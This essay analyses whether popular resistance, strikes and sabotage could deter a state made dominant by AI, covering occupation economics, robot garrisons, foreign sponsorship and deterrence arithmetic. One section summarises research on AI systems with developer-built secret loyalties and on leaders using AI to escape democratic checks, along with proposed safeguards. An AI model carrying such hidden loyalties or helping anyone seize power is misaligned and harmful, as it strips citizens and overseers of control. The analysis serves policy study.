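On the most generous assumptions, robots might cut the garrison for a country of 30 million from 600,000 people to 134,000. That estimate assumes the occupier wants to police everyone in the country. An AI-dominant power might only want the country's minerals, or only want to keep the country from becoming a threat, and would then need a far smaller garrison. Whether resistance could still deter it depends first on what it wants, and then on how harshly it would respond and whether anyone would help the resisters.

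### Whether insurgents would get AI too

Meserole's *Wars of None* (2018) describes two possible futures. In one, AI weapons become cheap, and insurgents put free object-recognition software on shop-bought drones to get something nearly as good as the state's weapons, which might shift the balance slightly in their favor. In the other, the side with the most cameras, data and computers can track everyone all the time. Armies have usually got information from civilians by offering services and protection or by using violence. Meserole called mass surveillance a third, "big brother" approach, which might remove the need for informants. He expected a mixture, with AI strengthening insurgents in weak states and making it harder for them to operate everywhere else.

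His second future has only partly arrived. Xinjiang comes closest, but the state there still relied on huge numbers of police and officials. In Myanmar, cheap drones helped the rebels first and then the army.

An AI-dominant power would have the advantages of scale almost by definition, but insurgents don't need to match it. The economics writer Noah Smith pointed out in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, first published in 2013, that bombers and tanks can destroy infantry but cost so much that men with AK-47s can still wear down a great power. Similarly, an insurgent could cut a power line with a drone several years out of date. How much that hurts the occupier depends on what it needs from the country.

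### If the occupier wants labour and taxes

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, concluded that ruthless invaders can make industrial societies work for them by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate. He studied the German occupations in both world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. His conclusion challenges the common view that conquest no longer pays because modern economies depend on skilled people who can refuse to work.

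One way to measure the profit is to compare what a conqueror takes abroad with what it mobilises at home:

value of a conquered economy = (share of its output the conqueror takes) / (share of output the conqueror mobilises at home)

If a government puts half of its own output into a war and takes a quarter of an occupied country's output, the ratio of the second share to the first is 0.5. *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), Alex Danchev's critical review in Times Higher Education, puts Liberman's overall estimate at about 0.5, which makes a "surly vassal" worth roughly half a committed ally.

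Industrial development helped the occupier more than it helped the resistance. A peasant can hide grain and live off his own fields, but a factory worker needs wages, coal and a ration card, and the occupier can cut off all three. Per person, West Europeans contributed far more to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Greeks or Ukrainians did. By most estimates, French payments to Germany in 1943 were roughly a third of national output or more. Russia's passport rules give it similar leverage over residents of occupied Ukraine.

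The Ruhr seems at first to show the opposite. France and Belgium occupied the region, a centre of German coal and steel, in January 1923 after Germany defaulted on its First World War reparations. When workers, officials and businesses refused to cooperate, France sent in more troops and widened the occupied area, according to Perlego's *Occupation of the Ruhr*, an extract from Melvyn Leffler's history of US policy. The occupiers also expelled German officials and their families and blockaded the region.

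The resistance hurt the Germans badly, according to 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016). Families sent 300,000 starving children to farms elsewhere in Germany. The German government subsidized idle mines and factories until this had helped destroy its currency, and on 26 September a new chancellor, Gustav Stresemann, called off the campaign.

France had apparently won, but it gained little. The historian Sally Marks later put the occupiers' net profit at nearly 900 million gold marks, less than half the fixed sum Germany owed in reparations every year. France's finances were worsening, so it turned for help to Britain and the United States, which did not want it to dominate Europe. The resulting settlement restarted reparations on condition that the French leave, and they had gone by 1925.

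Resistance in the Ruhr lasted less than nine months, and it lasted that long only because a government in unoccupied Germany paid for it. The French then left largely because they needed money from stronger states. A population under an AI-dominant power would probably have neither an outside government to fund its resistance nor an occupier that depended on stronger states.

Danchev's main objection is that Liberman defined profit too narrowly. Germany's conquests were unprofitable over a longer period because they brought Britain and later the United States into wars that destroyed the conqueror. Liberman accepted that the risk of such wars makes most expansion dangerous. He also thought, though nobody can test the claim, that if the German army had stayed loyal and brutal and the Allies had not come, occupied Europe "might still be working for the Nazis today." An AI-dominant power would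 have no coalition to fear, so Danchev's objection would lose most of its force and Liberman's narrow definition of profit would be nearly complete.

His result depends on the invader being willing to use repression. Invaders who held back for moral, diplomatic or economic reasons met mass opposition that spoiled their attempts at exploitation. Strikes and refusal would therefore still work against an AI-dominant power that wanted people's labour and was unwilling to starve or imprison them in large numbers.

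### If AI makes labour cheap and land expensive

Powerful countries mostly trade with weak ones instead of conquering them, and the economist Garett Jones has suggested this is a reason to doubt that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. The usual explanation is that people are the most valuable part of an economy. Most income in rich countries is payment for work, and an invader would kill or alienate the workers whose output it wanted. The United States could perhaps defeat Mexico, but it gets more from Mexicans by buying what they make.

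Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any work a person can, might remove this reason in four steps:

1. AI does the same work as people, so wages fall towards the cost of running the AI.
2. People then live mainly on what they own, such as land, minerals and buildings.
3. A conqueror can seize property much more easily than it can make people work well.
4. It can put its own AI to work on the seized land, so it loses little trade even if the former owners are gone.

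Some invented figures for the country of 30 million illustrate how AI could change V, the yearly value of holding it. Suppose that labour now produces $70 billion of its $120 billion output, and land and minerals produce $12 billion. A strike by half the workforce would cost an occupier up to $35 billion a year. If AI cut the value of labour's output to $5 billion and raised that of land and minerals to $40 billion, the same strike would cost up to $2.5 billion. The territory would still be worth taking, but its people could do much less to reduce its value by striking.

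The argument depends heavily on the first step, which has not happened for physical work. People still have to repair mines, ports and power stations, and today's robots fail at most everyday manual tasks. As long as an occupier needs local electricians for these repairs, they can resist by going on strike.

Even if every step happened, conquest might not be the cheapest way to get minerals. A power with that much automated industry would be very rich and could buy them, or mine its own territory and the sea floor, where nobody would attack its machines. Cheap labour makes conquest more attractive than it is today, but not necessarily more attractive than these alternatives.

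### Whether robots could guard the mines

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a 2026 post on the web forum LessWrong, led to a long argument about whether resistance would still deter an AI-dominant power. The post starts from a familiar theory that democracy spread partly because guns made large numbers of ordinary people militarily important. Its writer thinks mass-produced smart weapons may reverse this. A state could then build an army without popular support, and controlling automated infrastructure would matter more to it than taxing labour.

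One commenter replied that great powers can already win wars, and that guerrillas stop them by making the later occupation too expensive. On this view, an occupier gets almost nothing out of a modern economy unless people accept its rule as legitimate, and robots are no better than soldiers at persuading them. Liberman's evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim about legitimacy, since Western Europe worked for Germany for years without accepting German rule.

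Another participant answered that an occupier would need no legitimacy if its robots could secure the mines and other resources it used to build more robots. The first commenter replied that no practical number of robots could secure those resources against a truly hostile population, unless the occupier was willing to kill or expel the population.

By a rough calculation, guarding mines and infrastructure would take far fewer people than governing the country. Suppose the occupier wants to hold 50 mines, ports and power stations with 40 guard posts each, and 2,000 kilometres of railway and power line with a post at every kilometre. Soldiers could staff these 4,000 posts with 20,000 people, at five per post. If robots held the posts instead, with one operator position for every 20 posts, also staffed by five people, and a 52-person depot for every 120 posts, the job would take about 2,800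 people. Giving up on governing the country would therefore reduce the force from the original 600,000 to 20,000, and using robots would reduce it by only about 17,000 more.

The calculation leaves out what insurgents would do in response. They could concentrate their forces on one post at a time, and long lines such as pipelines are hard to protect. Insurgents in Iraq attacked the northern oil export pipeline so often that it was out of use for much of 2003 to 2007, even though well over 100,000 US troops were in the country.

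Sabotage closed one copper mine in the south-west Pacific but not another. On the island of Bougainville in Papua New Guinea, landowners angry about pollution and compensation stole explosives in late 1988 and blew up the pylons that carried power to the Panguna mine. The company closed it in May 1989. The mine had supplied more than two-fifths of the country's exports, but it never reopened, despite years of war. In Indonesian Papua, separatists cut the pipeline of an American company's copper mine in 1977 and have repeatedly attacked the mine that replaced it. Soldiers and police guard the newer mine, which has become one of the largest copper and gold mines in the world.

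Neither government had robots, and a few drones over the pylons might have kept the Panguna mine open. These cases suggest the commenter was wrong to say that a hostile population always wins, but they also show that a few dozen people can sometimes close a mine. Indonesia's large army and decades of patience seem to explain most of the difference in outcome, though the two populations were far smaller than 30 million and may not have been equally hostile.

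An occupier could also take a middle course between posting guards and emptying the whole country, by clearing the land around what it wanted. If the imaginary country had 60 people per square kilometre, clearing a five-kilometre radius around each of the 50 sites would expel about 236,000 people, and clearing one kilometre on either side of the lines would expel another 240,000. Together that is about 1.6 per cent of the population. The true number would be higher, because people tend to live near roads and jobs. Israel now holds most of Gaza's land with very few Palestinians on it, so such a strategy is plausible.

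### If it only wants rivals disarmed

The dominant power might not want any territory. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that the first state to build AI far beyond human ability could neutralise everyone else's defences with little effort, then stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* defines a power as having a decisive advantage if it can and would halt all others' development of stronger technology while continuing its own. A power could meet this definition without governing anyone.

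Popular resistance would have few ways to hurt the dominant power here. That power would target chip factories, data centres and laboratories, which are large, few and easy to find. It would station no soldiers on the streets, and a general strike in the disarmed country would do it no harm.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies kept Iraq weak for 12 years with UN inspections, sanctions and air patrols, and hardly any American troops inside the country. The policy largely worked, since Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons in 2003. But the US government did not believe this, and it invaded. A power that wanted to stop AI research could face the same uncertainty, especially if the necessary equipment became small enough to hide. It might then decide it needed inspectors everywhere, and eventually soldiers to protect them.

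Participants in the LessWrong debate disagreed about how much a power can achieve without occupation. One argued that recent wars are no longer about occupation, and that Russia would be content if Ukraine could not raise a serious army, and Israel if Iran could never rebuild its air defences. The other side answered that bombing can destroy a state's ability to fight abroad but can't change who rules it, and that Russia did try to replace Ukraine's government when it sent columns of tanks towards Kyiv in 2022. The first commenter conceded that limited aims don't suit every power, since the United States needs ships to be able to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and even a ragtag band of insurgents could make that too dangerous.

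At the other extreme, a power might want to remake another country's politics. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, is sceptical that AI would help much with this. He argues that the United States failed to impose the governments it wanted on Afghanistan and Iraq for reasons other than a lack of military capacity. AI might even make the task harder, because people may become more nationalist if they suspect that every message in the occupier's favour is machine-made propaganda. His argument is persuasive about remaking a country, but it applies much less to a power that only wants to destroy a laboratory.

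### How far the occupier would go

One participant in the LessWrong debate called the occupier's willingness to kill or expel people a "crux parameter", because the two sides mostly agreed about everything else. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* also counts willingness as part of power. Some terrorist group might be willing to use a weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity, but a democracy would not, so the weapon would not give a democracy a decisive advantage.

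The closest historical test is the decade or so after 1945. For much of it, the United States was the only state with practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Several senior officers wanted a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up, but the idea never got beyond a planning exercise. President Dwight Eisenhower rejected such a war, saying "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." This restraint is encouraging but not conclusive, because the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in reply, and the United States had few bombs in the first years. An AI-dominant power would have less reason to fear retaliation.

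The Fourth Geneva Convention forbids an occupier to deport people from occupied territory whatever its motive, and allows only temporary evacuations for their safety or for pressing military reasons. The Genocide Convention forbids killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in order to destroy the group, in whole or in part. Enforcement depends on other states. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for President Putin in March 2023 over the deportation of Ukrainian children, but no government has arrested him. International law would restrain a state that nobody could defeat mainly through that state's own judges, officials and soldiers, if they still had influence over it.

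Political restraint comes from voters, allies and trading partners. It is weaker when few of the occupier's own people die and the press pays little attention, as with the US air campaign in Somalia. It is also weaker in dictatorships, as the mild consequences China's leaders have faced for repression in Xinjiang suggest.

Resistance can also change how willing an occupier is to harm civilians. After Hamas's attack in October 2023, Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths to a degree that few Israelis would have accepted a week earlier. Armed attacks raise an occupier's costs, but they may also persuade its public to accept methods that make resistance much harder.

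Unarmed resistance gives an occupier less excuse for violence. A film of Indonesian soldiers shooting mourners in East Timor led the US to cut Indonesia's military training funds. But an AI-dominant power that wanted only land might not need local workers or care what viewers think, in which case neither strikes nor such films would restrain it.

### Machines that cannot refuse an order

Noah Smith predicted that "People Power" would end on the day robot armies became more cost-effective than human infantry. Stalin and Mao ruled by terror, but they needed people to carry it out, and their systems eventually softened. A robot army would obey its owner however unpopular the owner was. Smith imagined a rich elite behind walls, with robots guarding the farms and mines outside. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* similarly describes unmanned vehicles as "cheap,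 effective, and loyal weapons against protestors."

In *The future of war is the future of society*, a 2025 post on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith said that Ukraine had "utterly vindicated" his forecast, but he acknowledged that humans still piloted the drones. That is a large exception, because his argument was about armies that no longer need willing people, and a drone pilot can refuse an order. The war in Ukraine supports his forecast about weapons far better than his forecast about politics.

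Defection is a different problem for a foreign occupier than for a domestic ruler, because foreign soldiers seldom join the people they are occupying. The risk usually comes from local recruits, as in Mosul in 2004 and Afghanistan in 2021. Robots could remove much of that risk, but they could not replace what local recruits know about their neighbours. An occupier that still needed to find insurgents would therefore still need some people who could change sides.

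In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the same dependence inside a single country. People who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do the work of both. The paper warns about AI systems openly loyal to a head of state, systems with secret loyalties that a developer built in, and small groups with sole access to the most capable systems.

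This danger is serious for an occupied population because much of the pressure that ends occupations comes from the occupier's own voters, legislators and courts. If a leader used AI to escape their control, the political cost of the occupation, P in the ledger, could fall almost to zero. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that an AI able to dominate other states would also give whoever controlled it in the United States unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks to survive.

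Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards such as training AI to refuse to help with a coup, checking systems for hidden loyalties, and buying military AI from more than one developer. Machines that refused illegal orders could restrain an occupier better than human soldiers have, since soldiers often obey such orders. But the occupier would decide which orders were illegal. Its own citizens would have some say through elections, and Georgetown Security Studies Review's article suggests that people can also boycott the companies involved. People under occupation cannot vote for the government that rules them, and most would be too poor for their boycott to hurt those companies.

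A machine army also concentrates the risk of disloyalty. Thousands of soldiers have to desert before an ordinary army collapses, but one engineer with the right access might disable or redirect a whole fleet of robots. Rulers would therefore have to watch a small number of technicians closely, which is easier than watching a large army, but one failure would do far more damage.

### When no rival is left to help

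Insurgents who win usually have help from abroad. The strategist Jeffrey Record's main argument in *Beating Goliath* (2007) was that the weaker side's greater will and better strategy, which Mack and Arreguín-Toft emphasised, seldom bring victory without outside assistance. France helped the American rebels of the 1770s, China and the Soviet Union helped the Vietnamese communists, and the United States and Pakistan helped the Afghans who fought the Soviet army. Lyall and Wilson's finding on sponsors and foreign sanctuaries supports this argument.

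Sponsors may choose to help insurgents who already look likely to win, which would make the link between outside help and success seem stronger than it is. Islamic State took Mosul without a state sponsor, though it had a refuge in Syria. Insurgents who get outside help can still fail.

An AI-dominant power would make sponsorship much more dangerous. The Soviet Union could arm North Vietnam because the United States would not risk a nuclear war over it. A state without that protection would have to expect the dominant power to trace the weapons and punish it, and sponsors that feared punishment would not offer help in the first place. In Myanmar, Chinese pressure on groups along the border made one of them hand back a captured city.

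This does not depend on the sponsor being weak in every way. States whose nuclear weapons could survive a first strike might still risk giving some support, and Weisiger expects such weapons to keep protecting their owners' vital interests. One LessWrong commenter expects more governments to conclude that only nuclear weapons can protect them. It is doubtful that those governments could get the weapons in time, since the dominant power would have strong reasons to stop them.

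Emigrants could send insurgents money, and citizens of the dominant power could leak plans or sell parts. Insurgents can also make some of their own weapons, as Hamas has done with explosives recovered from unexploded Israeli bombs. Such sources can keep a movement alive, but they have rarely matched what a state can provide. Without a state sponsor, the most likely result is a long, low-level resistance that inflicts some losses on the occupier every year without seriously threatening its hold.

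### Stopping the attack or raising its price

Resistance deters only if the attacker expects it beforehand and thinks it will cost more than the territory is worth. Let q be the probability, in the attacker's own estimate, that resistance will be strong. Let G be its net gain if resistance turns out weak and L its net loss if resistance turns out strong. Attacking looks worthwhile if

(1 − q) × G > q × L

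which is the same as q < G / (G + L). The table uses invented values, in billions of dollars, to show how the threshold moves.

| What the attacker wants | G | L | Resistance deters if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour and taxes, using soldiers | 100 | 300 | 25% |
| Labour and taxes, using many robots | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Minerals, using robot guards | 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Disarmament by air strikes | 100 | 5 | 95% |

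In RAND's count, insurgents won outright in about 36 per cent of the insurgencies that had ended. An attacker that used this figure as its estimate of q would not attack in the first case but would in the other three. The comparison is rough, because resistance can hurt the occupier without winning and many occupied populations never start an insurgency. The values are also guesses, but the direction of the effect is probably right. Machines would weaken deterrence even without defeating a resistance movement if they reduced what the attacker loses when its optimism turns out to be wrong.

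The 1991 Gulf War is a good example of expected resistance stopping an army that had already won. The United States had driven Iraq's forces out of Kuwait and could probably have gone on to Baghdad. Seven years later, President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft wrote that doing so might have left the United States an occupying power in "a bitterly hostile land". The danger they described was a hostile occupation rather than the Iraqi army, though they also wanted to keep their coalition together.

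Twelve years later the same danger did not stop Bush's son from invading Iraq. General Eric Shinseki told the Senate that controlling the country would take several hundred thousand soldiers, and the deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called the estimate "wildly off the mark". Russia seems to have expected Ukraine to collapse within days in 2022. In both wars the population could impose heavy costs, but this did not deter the attackers because they did not believe it, so the costs fell on everyone after the invasion had begun.

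People can make the threat of resistance more believable by preparing for it in public. Sweden has sent every household a booklet saying that any report telling Swedes to stop resisting is false. In the Second World War, Switzerland prepared to blow up the Alpine railway tunnels that linked Germany with Italy. Germany never invaded, but Swiss banks and factories also did profitable business with it, so historians disagree about how much the threat to the tunnels mattered.

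Resistance would be less able to deter an AI-dominant attacker. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that work only while they are secret. Only the first kind can deter. An army can still use tanks it has paraded, but a resistance network that reveals its members and weapons stores gives a well-equipped attacker a list of targets. Better surveillance forces the network to hide more, so the attacker knows less about the resistance it would face.

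Threatening to destroy what the attacker wants suffers less from this problem, because a mine's pumps, a port's cranes and a refinery can be prepared for demolition without anyone hiding in the hills. Ore in the ground would survive, however, and an attacker with robot factories could rebuild the rest. Demolition would delay it, which matters more if it is in a hurry.

Even resistance that fails to deter could improve the terms of a settlement. One commenter in the LessWrong debate argued that rational states should always find a bargain that leaves both better off than a war, since the stronger one can usually get the resources it wants by threatening to fight. By this reasoning, a country that could make its mines costly to hold would get a better price for the ore. But the bargain has to last. If the dominant power's robots improve every year, resistance does it less harm every year, and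 it is increasingly tempted to demand more. The weaker country would know this when it signed, but might have no better option.

Governments that fear an AI-dominant power may act before one exists. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals who expected an AI to give its owner a decisive military advantage would have reason to attack the data centres and chip factories behind it before it was finished, even at some risk of nuclear war. A government that trusted its people to make any occupation unprofitable would have less reason to take that risk. But a dominant power could end that government's independence by threatening its laboratories or nuclear forces, without sending any soldiers for its people to resist.
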